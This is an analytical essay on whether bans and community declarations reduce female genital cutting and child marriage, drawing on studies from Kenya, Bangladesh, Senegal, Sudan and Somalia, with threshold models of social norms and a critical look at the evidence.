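The ban threatened a girl's path to adulthood. Charity Tirindi recalled that girls from neighbouring areas called her group cowards and "uncircumcised" until they planned their own initiation. Monica Kanana said older girls beat her and her friends until they joined in. Agnes Kirimi's grandmother told her she had been left alone with her "dirt".

Older women also stood to lose status. By tradition, a woman could join the women's council and gain authority in the community only once her eldest child was ready for initiation. These councils were fading by the 1950s, but women were still in charge of initiation. An all-male body abolished the ceremony that gave women their rank after a British official proposed the ban and excluded the one woman councillor from the debate.

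The women who traditionally did the cutting mostly stayed away at first, for fear of prosecution. Initiation, which had once included feasts, dances and months of instruction, became a hurried operation in a forest or maize field. Without the older women's supervision, most of the girls a government medical officer examined had made only shallow cuts, which did less damage than the traditional operation. But when the girls went home to heal, older women often inspected the result and cut them again.

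The episode may also have weakened the custom in the long run. Thomas writes that in some areas it seemed such a travesty of initiation that it strengthened a growing feeling that girls no longer needed to be initiated. Many women of the Ngaitana generation told her they chose not to have their daughters cut. But she interviewed mainly in places with better roads and more schooling, where cutting was said to be less common anyway.

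### Telling the mechanisms apart

The word "backlash" covers several processes here, and they call for different precautions. A rush to beat a deadline should produce a spike among people who would soon have followed the custom anyway, and it should fade once the deadline passes. India fits this pattern well, but Meru does not, because the girls had no period of notice and the movement continued for three years after the ban. A government can prevent such a rush by making a law take effect immediately or by not announcing the date.

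Defending a group against an outside power explains the events of 1929 to 1931 better than those of 1956. Some older women protested outside a district office in 1956, singing that the ban was a plot to make young women infertile, wipe out the Meru and take their land. But almost all of Thomas's interviewees denied any direct connection with Mau Mau, and few of the women who had defied the ban as girls could remember the official reasons for it. Thomas warns against treating the episode simply as resistance to colonial rule. The girls were mainly proving their courage as an age group and claiming their place as adults, and a ban from an independent Kenyan government would have threatened that just as much.

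Secret cutting in Meru is well documented. In *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe cite Thomas's research among their evidence that people may deliberately thwart a mandate. That is fair, but it would be a stretch to cite the same research as proof that the mandate made cutting more common. Secrecy removed the ceremony and the experienced cutters, and it made any later count unreliable.

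A penalty can also reduce the respect people earn for complying. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a model by the economists Bénabou and Tirole in which people earn respect for doing something admirable that few others do. Once the state fines those who keep a custom, neighbours can no longer tell whether someone gave it up on principle or to avoid the fine. By this reasoning, a fine works worst when hardly anyone has abandoned the custom yet. This is a plausible explanation for why early bans struggle, though neither the Indian nor the Kenyan evidence tests it.

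### A controlled test in Bangladesh

Bangladesh was part of British India and kept the 1929 Act, with the minimum age for brides raised to 18, until 2017. Even so, 59% of women aged 20 to 24 in a national survey had married before 18. The new law increased the maximum penalty from one month in prison or a fine of 1,000 taka (about $12.50) to two years, a fine of 100,000 taka, or both. It also added an exception that lets a court approve a marriage at any age if it is in the minor's best interests.

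*Can the Law Affect Attitudes and Behaviour* (Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj, 2024) reports an experiment from mid-2018, when the government had not yet published the rules for applying the law. The researchers showed 1,757 adults in 80 village clusters a short film about the marriage of a 15-year-old girl. They randomly assigned households to one of three versions, almost identical shot by shot. The control version mentioned the old penalties, the second mentioned the new ones, and the third mentioned the new penalties and the exception. The researchers also randomly varied how many of a woman's relatives they interviewed and showed the film to.

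The researchers looked for what legal scholars call an expressive effect, in which a law changes behaviour by signalling what society approves of, even if nobody enforces it. They didn't find one. Hearing about the harsher penalties did not change people's average view of the right age for a girl to marry. Men who heard about the new law, with or without the exception, gave an age 8 to 10 months lower than other men did, but this difference was only marginally significant, and they were no more likely to approve of marriage before 18.

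People's expectations of others shifted more. In homes with an unmarried adolescent girl, people who heard only about the harsher penalties were 14 to 15 percentage points less likely to think that neighbours and relatives would approve of parents who let a daughter delay marriage. Yet the same people gave more money to a charity that works against child marriage. Amirapu and colleagues suggest that the charity's mediation appealed to families as a way to settle disputes without the police.

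The researchers then telephoned mothers to ask whether their daughters had married. The table covers girls who were 13 to 17 and unmarried when the families saw the film.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of hearing about penalties | Effect of hearing about penalties and exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married within 5 months | 1.2% | +7.2 points | +2.4 points (not significant) |
| Married within 10 months | 5.3% | +7.3 points (marginally significant) | +3.9 points (not significant) |
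| Accepted an offer within 5 months, among families that received one | 3.2% | +20.3 points | +11.2 points (not significant) |

News of a tougher law against child marriage therefore seems to have caused child marriages. But the five-month figures cover only 261 girls, so if the groups were roughly equal in size, the effect was about six extra marriages. All the families also lived under the same law, so the experiment measured the effect of hearing about the penalties, not the effect of the law itself.

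Part of the explanation is probably a rush to marry before the deadline, like the one in India. Before the rules came out in November 2018, girls aged 14 to 17 in families that had heard only about the penalties were marrying at about eight times the rate of the control group. Afterwards they were still marrying at 3.7 times the control group's rate, so a deadline can't fully explain the difference.

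Amirapu and colleagues think that family elders also hardened their position. In their model, elders announce a customary age of marriage and gain prestige when families marry their daughters close to it. Suppose the custom is 15, the law says 18, and elders gain nothing from families more than two years away from the custom. Some families prefer 16 or 17, which gives the elders a reason to raise the custom a little. If harsher penalties make those families wait until 18, the elders no longer gain prestige from them. The remaining families are more traditional, so the elders do better by lowering the custom. If the custom had started at 17, the law-abiding families would still have been within two years of it, and the same penalties would have led the elders to raise it.

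The model implies that a moderate law should provoke less resistance, and the researchers conclude that the exception did soften the backlash. The evidence is weak. Marriage rates did not differ significantly between the two new versions of the film. Over the longer period to February 2020, girls aged 14 to 17 whose families had heard about the exception married at 7.7 times the control group's rate, compared with 5.1 times for those whose families had heard only about the penalties. The explanation may also have been partly formed in hindsight, since Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj reported only attitudes and donations in the summary of an earlier working paper, and favoured other theories there.

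The film's effect differed by who watched it, which is some evidence for the role of the elders. When both the mother and a father or family elder watched the version about penalties, the girl's chance of marrying within ten months rose by 15 percentage points. When only the mother watched, neither new version had a clear effect. Amirapu and colleagues infer that these mothers kept the news from the rest of the family.

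## Senegal: village declarations alongside a national ban

Villagers in Senegal first jointly pledged to stop cutting girls in July 1997, a year and a half before parliament made the practice a crime. The Wolof, the country's dominant ethnic group, do not practice cutting, but it has long been common among the Bambara, the Mandinka and the Pulaar-speaking Fulani. Declarations and the ban have coexisted since 1999, which makes Senegal a good place to study whether they help each other but also makes it hard to measure the effect of either alone.

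### How the classes work

The declarations grew out of adult classes that Tostan ("breakthrough" in Wolof), a Senegalese organisation, has taught since the 1990s. Mackie, in *Female Genital Cutting*, describes an early version of the course, which took eighteen months and had six modules of 24 two-hour sessions each. Participants, mostly women, started with problem solving and hygiene, moved on to preventing deaths from childhood diarrhoea, and finished by learning to manage money, lead groups and work out whether a village project would pay. They also learned to read, write and calculate, often using their own proverbs, songs and plays. A facilitator approved by the village taught in a local language.

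Cutting came up only after all this, in a further module on women's health. Mackie thinks the order mattered, because outsiders who arrive with a single concern arouse justified suspicion. After more than a year, participants had tried Tostan's advice on other things and could judge whether to trust it. Facilitators did not accuse parents of deliberately harming their daughters and never told anyone what to do. Mackie considers this essential, since people who feel pushed tend to resist.

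In 2001 Tostan taught a six-month version of its program in 90 villages of Kolda, a poor southern region where about 88% of women had undergone cutting. *The Tostan program* (Diop, Faye and colleagues, 2004) reports that about 30 people joined each class, and Tostan expected them to spread what they learned. Committees from neighbouring villages met to compare experiences and plan joint decisions, and delegates then met for a public declaration. Tostan tries to bring in whole villages whose children marry one another, whereas the Chinese pledge societies signed up families.

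The method can go wrong. In one Kolda village, an informant said that the facilitator did a poor job of introducing the subject of cutting and the village head called for the class to close. All nine men who had promised to take part dropped out, and the son of the women's group president demanded that the villagers tear down the hut where the class met.

### Malicounda Bambara and its neighbours

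The first declaration came from Malicounda Bambara, a village of about 3,000 people. Its class had 39 participants and a Wolof facilitator. When the facilitator raised cutting, the women refused to take part and started speaking Bambara among themselves. After several days they began to compare experiences and realised that many of them had suffered similar health problems, which each had put down to some other cause because nobody talked about them. A former cutter from a nearby village told them she had stopped thirty years earlier, after the operation almost killed her own daughter. The imam ruled that Islam did not require cutting and revealed that his own daughters were uncut.

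In September 1996 the women decided to try to end cutting in the village. They persuaded their husbands and the religious and traditional leaders, and on 31 July 1997 Malicounda announced that it had stopped the practice.

Some Bambara, Mandinka and Sosse people nearby sent the women hostile messages, which left them hurt and depressed. The women defended their decision and travelled to two other villages with Tostan classes to discuss it. The women of Nguerigne Bambara renounced cutting that November. But the people of Keur Simbara, a much smaller place, said they could not stop without consulting their extended family in ten villages near the town of Joal.

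Two men took on the job, one a class facilitator and the other a 66-year-old imam who had taken the course. They went from village to village for eight weeks, at first afraid that people would chase them out. In February 1998, fifty delegates from thirteen villages, representing 8,000 people, met at Diabougou and jointly declared an end to cutting. The ten villages of relatives had never taken the course and asked for it in the declaration.

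Mackie had published his marriage-market theory in 1996, but the Senegalese reformers had not heard of it. He regards Keur Simbara's answer as support for the theory because the villagers themselves saw that a change had to include the people they married. His reading is fair, but people might also consult their relatives out of respect, or because older relatives have a say in what happens to a girl.

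In June 1998 eighteen Fulani villages in Kolda, led by Medina Cherif, made their own declaration. Few Wolof live there, so the villagers had no local Wolof majority to imitate. This is his stronger reply to the suggestion that the Bambara gave up cutting to fit in with their Wolof neighbours.

### What happened in Kolda

The best-known evaluation of Tostan covers the 2001 classes in Kolda. The peer-reviewed version is Diop and Askew (2009), *The effectiveness of a community-based education program*, and the 2004 report contains the detailed figures. The researchers studied 20 of the 90 villages, chosen to match the full group in language, size and location. They compared these with 20 villages of similar size and ethnicity in another part of the region, where Tostan had no classes. Ball's *Prevalence of Female Genital Cutting Declines in Senegalese Villages Following Educational Program*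 dates the first survey to December 2000 and the last to January 2003.

| Measure | Programme villages, 2000 | Participants, 2003 | Non-participants in the same villages, 2003 | Comparison villages, 2000 | Comparison villages, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughters aged 5–10 who were uncut | 21% | 49% | 44% | 20% | 21% |
| Daughters aged 0–4 who were uncut | 68% | 78% | 83% | 77% | 81% |
| Women who approved of cutting | 72% | 16% | 28% | 89% | 60% |
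| Women who intended to cut daughters in future | 71% | 12% | 23% | 89% | 54% |

The share of daughters aged 5 to 10 who were uncut more than doubled among women who attended the classes and hardly changed in the comparison villages. It rose almost as much among women in the same villages who did not attend, which suggests considerable spillover within villages. The declaration at Karcia in June 2002 probably explains little of this increase. About 300 villages sent representatives, but only 26% of class participants and 7% of non-participants who had heard of the declaration went to it.

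There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Tostan and its local partners chose the 90 villages, and women's approval of cutting was already lower there than in the comparison villages. The researchers did not follow the same mothers over time. Only 64% of the women who had signed up for classes attended, and a drought sent many people to the cities before the last survey. The statistical tests appear to treat each girl's outcome as independent, although girls in the same village are likely to have similar outcomes, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Molly Melching, who directed Tostan, co-wrote the report.

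Above all, the researchers relied on parents to say whether their daughters had been cut, and cutting had been a crime since 1999. A simple calculation shows that this matters. The last survey came 25 months after the first, so girls aged 5 to 10 in it had been roughly 3 to 8 when the classes began. If their ages were evenly spread, two-thirds had then been 5 to 8, and about 21% of girls around that age were uncut. The other third had been 3 or 4, and the first survey implies that at most about 59% of girls that age were uncut. So even if every family had stopped cutting on the first day of class, only about 34% of the girls would have been uncut two years later (two-thirds of 21% plus one-third of 59%).

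Mothers who took the classes reported 49%. Either the last survey happened to include more families who had never cut their daughters, or some mothers hid the truth. The figures for daughters over 10 point towards concealment. Most of the girls in this group who were cut had been cut before the ban, and the share of all daughters over 10 whom mothers reported as uncut did not rise. That share should have risen if the last survey had reached more families who never cut.

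Attitudes still changed far more in the programme villages than elsewhere, and some families probably stopped cutting their daughters. But the real rise by 2003 in the share of girls this age who were uncut was probably no more than about 13 percentage points, less than half the rise mothers reported.

### A smaller estimate, and villages that only half stopped

A separate study found an effect of about that size. In a thesis, the economist Camilotti examined a later round of Tostan's work in 32 Kolda villages, some with the programme and some without. She compared cutting rates among girls who were still at risk while the programme ran with rates among girls who had already passed the usual age. The difference between these groups was about 8 percentage points larger in the programme villages. The two sets of villages had followed similar paths before the programme began, and the result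 survived a statistical check designed for small numbers of villages. But like the earlier evaluation, the study depends on what families told interviewers about an illegal act.

The pattern within villages fits poorly with the marriage game's all-or-nothing prediction. In two of the programme villages no family stopped cutting, and in the rest only some families did. In the most successful village, 40% of the girls at risk were uncut. Camilotti measured only the short-term effect, so some of these villages may have been partway through a longer change.

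Cutting later fell in the villages without the programme too. Camilotti studied 150 girls in those villages to see whether the idea of abandoning cutting had spread through marriage. A girl was no less likely to be cut if a wife in her household came from a programme village. She was about 17 percentage points less likely to be cut if a brother or sister of one of her parents lived in a programme village. However, this result was only marginally significant and appeared only when Camilotti compared households within the same village. It is slight evidence that relatives spread the idea more than marriage partners did.

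Camilotti also asked who knew about the declarations. Leaders of almost all the villages without the programme said their village had attended one, but only 10% of residents in those villages said so. The rest either said the village had not attended or did not know. When she asked leaders why they had gone, most answered that someone had invited them, and leaders in only one village mentioned giving up cutting. Many of these leaders attended without being willing to stop, whereas critics usually worry that declarations gather only people who were already willing.

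A declaration can reassure a family about its daughter's marriage only if the family has heard of it and believes others will keep to it. Even in the programme villages of the earlier study, only 69% of women participants who knew of the Karcia declaration expected people to respect it, and 45% of other women did. The number of declarations is therefore a poor guide to how many families have stopped cutting. Orchid Project, a charity that works against the practice, reports that 723 Senegalese communities, involving more than 266,800 people, made declarations under a United Nations programme between 2014 and 2017.

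### Returning years later

UNICEF's *Long-Term Evaluation of the Tostan Programme in Senegal* (2008) revisited three regions to study cutting among girls, their age at marriage and how villages had organised their part in the declarations. Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme on the abandonment*, used interviews to study villages that had taken part in 1998 and 1999. They found that many people stopped cutting after a declaration, but that nobody had followed up in the field and families who gave up the practice had no support. Such interviews can show what went wrong after the declarations, but not how many girls escaped cutting.

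A randomised trial would settle more, but Tostan has decided against one. According to *Evaluations & Research*, Tostan's own list of studies, Tostan and the research firm IDinsight assessed in 2021 whether an experimental or quasi-experimental design could usefully test the current three-year programme. They concluded, in an assessment published in March 2022, that the changes needed for such a study would distort the programme and make it less effective.

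This objection has some merit. Tostan wants neighbouring villages to influence one another, whereas an experiment needs comparison villages that the programme does not influence. Choosing single villages by lottery would also split up groups that need to act together. But researchers could in principle randomise whole clusters of villages, if they had enough clusters and money, and the Sierra Leone trial shows that an experiment on community discussion of cutting is possible. Tostan's refusal may be reasonable, but it leaves one of the most admired programmes in this field without a randomised test.

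### The law of 1999

Parliament banned cutting in January 1999. Anyone who cuts a girl, or orders it done, risks six months to five years in prison, or hard labour for life if the girl dies. The member who introduced the bill said nobody would really go to jail. Police made two arrests in the first year, but the authorities dropped the charges after a public outcry. Later cases ended in convictions and attracted heavy press coverage.

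Shell-Duncan, Wander and colleagues (2014) did the most detailed study of how villagers responded. They interviewed people at length in villages near the Gambian border, then surveyed 265 women and 82 husbands. Nearly everyone knew of the law, but few knew what it contained. Villagers had not heard of any prosecutions, yet 80% agreed that someone who openly broke the law needed to worry about punishment. Because the law was vague to them, people imagined that it covered more than it did and feared it more.

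Fear affected people differently. Among the 137 women from families that traditionally cut, 36% still supported the custom and kept to it. Another 31% supported it but had stopped because of pressure from other people or circumstances, and 20% had stopped willingly. Women who had stopped willingly rated the law as much more powerful than women who kept to the custom did. The law may have helped change their minds, but women who had stopped also had less reason to understate its power.

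Some people resented the ban as an attempt by groups that don't cut girls to make everyone else become like them. After one tense group discussion, participants stood up and chanted that they would not let their culture be destroyed. Others said that families now cut girls secretly, without the old celebrations, and prefer to do it in infancy because neighbours notice when an older girl disappears for weeks to recover.

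National data are consistent with this. Camilotti (2016), in *Interventions to Stop Female Genital Cutting and the Evolution of the Custom*, used health surveys to compare girls born in years and regions where the authorities had enforced the law with girls born elsewhere or earlier. Families in the first group cut their daughters almost a year younger, but she found no significant effect on how many girls they cut. She thinks the need for secrecy turned a public ritual into a private act, which families could carry out at any age. Cutting girls younger is a real harm, because a younger child has even less chance to object or ask for help, but it isn't backlash.

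Diop and colleagues thought that Tostan's classes had also led some families to cut girls earlier, but their evidence is weak. In 2003, 88% of girls under two in the programme villages were uncut, compared with all 26 girls in the comparison villages. The programme villages had started at 87%, so the difference existed before the classes began.

### Did the ban and the declarations help each other?

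Malicounda and Medina Cherif made their declarations before the 1999 ban, so the declarations did not need a ban to get started. Soon after the law passed, Mackie wrote that he expected it to provoke defiance and also to give people one more argument for stopping, and it did both.

The clearest example of a village declaration and the national ban working together comes from the border study. A woman took her seven-year-old daughter to The Gambia, where cutting was then legal, and the girl later told her friends what had happened. After its declaration, the village had set up a committee to watch for families who broke the agreement. A former member of such a committee said that in a case like this, it told the family to pay a fine or face the authorities, and the family paid. Senegalese law did not cover cutting abroad, but the threat helped enforce the village's own agreement.

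The ban also gave people a reason to want a declaration. Some villagers had kept cutting after 1999 and feared arrest, so they welcomed Tostan as a way for everyone to stop together. One woman said the campaign had "made the law stronger". In Kolda, an 18-year-old participant told the evaluators that people in her area had stopped two years earlier, after the authorities imprisoned a whole family near Dabo. Most men in the Kolda villages, with or without the programme, thought enforcing the law would help the change last.

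Other evidence suggests that the ban made Tostan's work harder. The share of men who believed that Islam recommends cutting rose from 25% to 48% in the comparison villages, and from 14% to 34% among men who took the classes. Diop and colleagues attribute this to an influential Pulaar religious leader who spoke out in response to the law. The rise is the closest thing to backlash in the Senegalese evidence, because more men came to accept one of the reasons for cutting. But the share of men in the comparison villages who planned to cut their daughters fell from 78% to 56% over the same period.

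If people who continue the practice after a declaration do so in secret, families can't easily tell whether their neighbours have kept their word, and neither can researchers.

The Kolda comparison doesn't fully separate the programme's influence from the ban's. People in both sets of villages lived under the ban, so the ban alone can't explain why the programme villages changed more. But the border study suggests that a law has more effect where people are already arguing about the custom, and the classes started such arguments. In 2003, 93% of participants reported discussions of cutting in their village over the past year, compared with 1% of women in the comparison villages. The evaluation therefore measured what the classes achieved in a country with a ban, and they might have achieved less without one. Tostan's radio programme also reached the comparison villages, and some women there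 credited it with changing their minds.

The ban probably helped most where many people already had doubts about cutting. It was also easier to introduce in Senegal than it would be in a country where nearly everyone practises cutting, because Senegalese who practise it know they are a minority.

### Cutting in Senegal today

The latest national survey, the *Enquête Démographique et de Santé Continue 2023*, aimed to interview about 16,000 women. It estimated that 20.1% of women aged 15 to 49 and 12.9% of girls under 15 had been cut, according to UNFPA's *Senegal Country Snapshot*. In 2019 the figures were 25% and 16.1%, a ministry official said in SenePlus' *Baisse de la prévalence des mutilations génitales féminines au Sénégal*.

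The figure for adult women is slow to reflect changes in the practice. Most Senegalese families who cut their daughters do so before the age of five, so a woman who was 35 in 2023 had almost certainly passed the age of risk before Malicounda's declaration. The figure for girls is a better guide to recent behaviour, but it is more likely to be too low, because some of the youngest girls may still be cut and mothers have a reason to conceal cutting.

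The custom is also concentrated in certain regions, which national averages don't show. Among women aged 15 to 49, the rate is 83% in Matam, 80.9% in Sédhiou, 71.3% in Kédougou and 68.4% in Kolda. In the late 1990s, when Sédhiou was still part of Kolda, researchers estimated a rate of 88% in Kolda, so the decline among adult women has been modest in the area where Tostan's evaluators worked. Villages are still making declarations. In Kédougou's Salémata district, 51 villages signed one at Ethiolo in 2023, and SenePlus' *L'excision en recul* reports that another 21 communities followed in 2024.

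## Sudan and Somalia: testing whether cutting is held in place by the need to match others

In Kolda, some families gave up cutting while their neighbours continued, a split that should not last if the marriage game is right. But those figures came from asking parents about a crime, so a defender of the theory could argue that the answers were inaccurate. In Sudan, the economists Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt and their colleagues found a way to measure cutting without asking parents.

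In the marriage game, the share of families who cut moves away from the dividing line, toward either zero or 100%. If the game describes cutting correctly, a survey of many communities should find some near zero, some near 100% and a gap in the middle.

### Henna on the toenails

In the Sudanese state of Gezira, children start school at six, and the state hires doctors to examine them. Families there usually have a girl cut in the summer before she starts school, or earlier, and put henna on her feet when they do. Young girls wear henna at no other time, and traces stay on their toenails for weeks. In June and July 2013, photographers and doctors visited one school in each of 45 communities. The photographers took pictures of the feet of nearly every girl starting school, about 2,300 girls. The doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the usual local word for cutting, and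 when.

Efferson and colleagues used both sources to estimate the cutting rate in each community. One community had a rate of 100%. The other 44 had rates between 0% and 100%, and when the researchers ranked them from lowest to highest, the rates rose gradually with no gap.

They also compared three statistical models of the data, using a score that penalises complexity and in which lower is better. A model with a single rate for all communities scored 434. A model with two rates, one for communities that had settled on cutting and one for those that had settled against it, scored 320. A model that let every community differ scored 270, even after the penalty for its 44 parameters. This comparison is slightly unfair to the theory, because communities that had settled on the same norm would still differ somewhat for accidental reasons, so the missing gap is the more convincing result.

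Attitudes showed no divide either. The researchers gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily a person links drawings of cut and uncut girls with pleasant or unpleasant words and is harder to fake than a survey answer. If some marriage markets had a norm of cutting and others a norm against it, the scores should form two humps, one on each side of zero. They formed a single hump close to zero, both overall and within each community. The scores did reflect real differences, since communities with more cutting had less favourable scores for uncut girls (a rank correlation of −0.49). But individual scores are noisy, which could blur two nearby humps into one.

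Evidence from West Africa points the same way. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott cite a study of 13 countries in which Bellemare and colleagues attributed 87% of the variation in the persistence of cutting to differences between households and individuals, so differences between villages, regions or countries explain little of it. But Bellemare's study is mainly about attitudes, and neighbours can disagree privately about a custom they all follow. The Gezira study is stronger evidence against the marriage game because it measured what families did.

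### Marriage markets and wider norms

A defender of Mackie's theory could reply that a village is not the same as a marriage market. If one market covers several villages, the prediction still holds, because a market that moves towards universal cutting does so in all its villages. But the prediction may fail in a village with two markets, one for families who cut and one for families who don't.

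Efferson and colleagues asked 2,458 adults, each from a different household, whether their family would refuse a marriage with another local family because of its practice on cutting. Answers differed within every community. The researchers then built a larger version of the game, in which families could choose whether to insist on a match and could sort themselves into separate marriage markets. They found no conditions under which a community would stay mixed.

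This answers the objection for communities that have settled, but not for those that are still changing. A family makes a new decision only when another daughter reaches the age for cutting, so a village might take a generation to change from one extreme to the other, and a survey in a single summer could catch it halfway. For 44 of 45 communities to be halfway at once, something would have had to start them all changing at about the same time. A national campaign might do that, but one summer's data can't show whether it did. Girls whose families waited until after the medical exam would also have counted as uncut, but late cutting could explain the whole pattern only if it were common and varied smoothly from place to place.

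The other reply is that Bicchieri's definition of a norm does not require a marriage market or universal compliance, and the number of others a person needs to see following the rule can vary from person to person. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, state the theory in this broader way, in terms of the serious social consequences uncut women face.

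Families in mixed communities may well care about the consequences of not matching others. Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 parents in five regions of Ethiopia for *Does it matter what others think?* (2025). Many who said that cutting should stop still planned to cut a daughter. Parents overestimated local support for the practice, and this error was correlated with their plans to cut.

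This second reply seems right, and the title *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* is too strong. The version published in *Science* has a narrower title, *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*. But campaigners liked the marriage game because it implied that the last families would follow once enough others had stopped. The wider definition of a norm removes that guarantee, because it allows a norm to hold for some families and not for their neighbours.

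### Families with different thresholds

Efferson and his colleagues concluded that the families who cut do not all face the same need to match others, though not that families ignore one another. They suspected that each family has its own threshold for how many others must stop cutting before it will stop too. Granovetter's model shows how such differences could produce the pattern in Gezira.

Let q(t) be the share of families who are not cutting at time *t*. Let F(x) be the share of families whose threshold is *x* or lower. If 30% of families have stopped, every family with a threshold of 30% or less will not cut when it next decides. So

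q(t+1) = F(q(t))

Change stops when F(q) = q. If all families have the same threshold, F jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, which gives the marriage game its single tipping point.

Other distributions have no tipping point. Suppose that 30% of families would never cut and 30% always would, whatever their neighbours did, while the other 40% have thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then F(q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. If every family cuts at first, the share not cutting rises to 30%, then 42%, then 47%, and settles at 50%. If a campaign gets everyone to stop for a while, the share falls to 70%, then 58%, then 53%, and again settles at 50%. Cutting and non-cutting families go on living next door to each other, even though 40% of families base their choice on what their neighbours do.

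People in mixed communities may therefore still conform a good deal. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe how the economist Lindsey Novak estimated the spread of thresholds in communities in Burkina Faso. Her data suggest that some communities had a tipping point and others did not. They also report a randomised trial of the Tipping Point Initiative, which tried to reduce child marriage in 51 communities in Bangladesh by working with several groups of residents at once. The initiative had no significant average effect on behaviour.

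### Whom to persuade first

Starting with the people most willing to listen, as campaigners naturally do, can be a poor choice when families differ in how many others must stop cutting before they will. Suppose ten families all cut. The first will stop once one other family has stopped, the second once two others have, and so on. The tenth needs ten others, but there are only nine, so it will never stop on its own. All ten keep cutting, because even the first is waiting for another family to stop.

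Suppose a campaign has enough money to convert three of ten families for good, and each of the others will stop cutting once enough families have stopped. If it converts the three most willing, nobody else stops, because the next family needs four others to have stopped. If it converts the three most resistant, the families that need one, two and three others stop as well. That makes six, which is enough for the families needing four, five and six. The last family needs seven others and now has nine, so everyone stops.

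In the first case the campaign spent its effort on families who would have followed anyone's lead, and relied on social pressure to change the families who were harder to persuade. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, prove more generally that if everyone a campaign targets gives up the custom, targeting a random sample produces at least as much spillover as targeting a willing one, and targeting a resistant sample produces at least as much as targeting a random one.

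Resistant families are hard to convert, so the three researchers also assume that the chance of success falls as a family's threshold rises. One of their rules, applied to the ten families, gives a 90% chance of converting the family that needs one other to stop, 80% for the family that needs two, and no chance for the family that needs ten. The table shows how many of the ten would stop on average, including those who follow the converted families.

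| Families the campaign approaches | If all three agree | If resistant families agree less often |
|---|---|---|
| Three most willing | 3 | 2.6 |
| Three at random | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Three most resistant | 10 | 2.3 |

Approaching the most resistant families changes from the best plan to the worst. Choosing families at random is less affected because the selection usually includes a moderately resistant family, which is both persuadable and useful. But the example depends on evenly spaced thresholds. Each family that stops is just enough to bring in the next, so a gap in the sequence could halt the process.

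Efferson and his co-authors simulated 121 distributions of thresholds to see how far such results generalise. The campaign's choice of target mattered mainly when willing and resistant people were fairly evenly balanced. Where most people were already willing to stop, spillovers were large whatever the campaign did, and where most were resistant, there were hardly any. When resistant people were also less responsive to the campaign, the choice of target made little difference to spillovers in most simulations. A bigger campaign still helped by converting more people directly.

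They also let like-minded people cluster. This sometimes helped small campaigns, because abandonment could take hold in one cluster before it had much support elsewhere. The Chinese pledge societies relied on something similar when members promised their sons to one another's daughters. More often clustering hurt campaigns, because families who had stopped mostly knew others who already agreed with them. A random sample did best here too, because it usually put a few converts in every cluster.

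The most stubborn problem arose when families wanted to set their group apart from another. In this version of the model, a family sometimes looks at its own group and tends to copy the majority, and sometimes looks at the other group and tends to do the opposite. The more weight families give to being different, the less a campaign spreads. The two groups can settle into opposite customs, with one cutting partly because the other does not. Efferson and his co-authors suggest giving the group that cuts a less harmful way to mark itself out, much as some communities in Sierra Leone chose a new sign for their initiation ceremony. They doubt this would work where people want to differ from the reformers themselves, and cite Meru as an example.

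All this makes a committed minority a less dependable way to change a norm than it appears in laboratory experiments, where players usually don't care which convention wins. It also counts against charities' common practice of working with people and places already inclined to stop cutting. That may be the cheapest way to get the first families to stop, but it is probably a poor way to get the rest to follow.

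### Four versions of a film

Local disagreement can also help a campaign. For *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting* (2016), Vogt, Zaid and colleagues made four 90-minute films about an extended family in rural Sudan. All four had the same main plot of love, intrigue and forgiveness. The control film contained only this plot, while in the other three, relatives also spent about 27 minutes arguing over whether to cut the family's daughters.

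In the "values" film, the family argues about health, religion and whether cutting makes a girl well behaved. A well-known Sudanese sheikh, playing himself, explains on television that Islam does not require cutting. In the "marriageability" film, the family worries about finding husbands for the girls. They learn that other local families have stopped, watch a public declaration on television and realise that the girls could marry within the extended family until more people give up cutting. This plot dramatises Mackie's idea of the smallest workable group. The fourth film combines both sets of arguments. All three films about cutting end with the grandfather agreeing to stop and comparing cutting to facial scarring, a Sudanese custom that is already dying out.

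In the first experiment, 189 people in five communities took the implicit association test straight after watching a film. Of those who saw the control film, 36% had favourable associations with uncut girls, compared with 67 to 73% of those who saw one of the three other films. The three films had similar average effects, of 55 to 64% of a standard deviation.

The second experiment was much larger, with 7,729 people in 122 communities. Because neighbours talk about films, the researchers assigned each group of neighbouring communities to a single film. They tested people several weeks before the screening and again about a week after it. Only the combined film still had a significant effect, which fell to 10 or 11% of a standard deviation. Nearly all of the change came from people whose attitudes to uncut girls were already relatively favourable. Those with the most negative attitudes did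 not change, and the 2020 model's assumption that resistant people respond least is based on this result.

Nobody followed the viewers for longer than a few weeks or checked whether any girl escaped cutting, so the experiment shows a small shift in attitudes that lasted about a week. The combined film did better than the control film, but that alone does not prove it did better than the other two.

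The first experiment is more informative about why families cut. Arguments about marriage persuaded people as much as arguments about health and religion did, in the same state where the henna study had found no sign of a shared marriage norm. Marriage seems to worry many families in Gezira, but it doesn't seem to determine what a whole community does.

### Somalia's move to a milder form

About 98% of Somali women have undergone cutting, so a survey like the one in Gezira would find nearly every community close to 100%. That would fit the marriage game, but it would fit equally well with nearly everyone wanting the practice.

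The kind of cutting has changed in Somalia. The traditional form is infibulation, which Somalis call Pharaonic circumcision. The cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening for urine and menstrual blood. The alternative, called Sunna, leaves the vagina open. It is milder but can still involve removing the clitoris and the inner labia.

*A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 4,130 households in 141 communities. Nearly all women cut before the early 1990s had undergone infibulation. A sharp switch to Sunna began in the late 1990s, and most girls now undergo that form. Around the same time, after a series of human-rights campaigns, religious leaders turned against infibulation and endorsed Sunna as consistent with Islam.

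A community passing a tipping point could switch this fast, but so could one where religious leaders changed many people's private beliefs at about the same time. As with footbinding in Tinghsien, speed alone doesn't show that families were waiting for one another. A family that moved to Sunna early also took a smaller risk than one that stopped cutting altogether, because its daughter was still cut.

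### When the milder form becomes the norm

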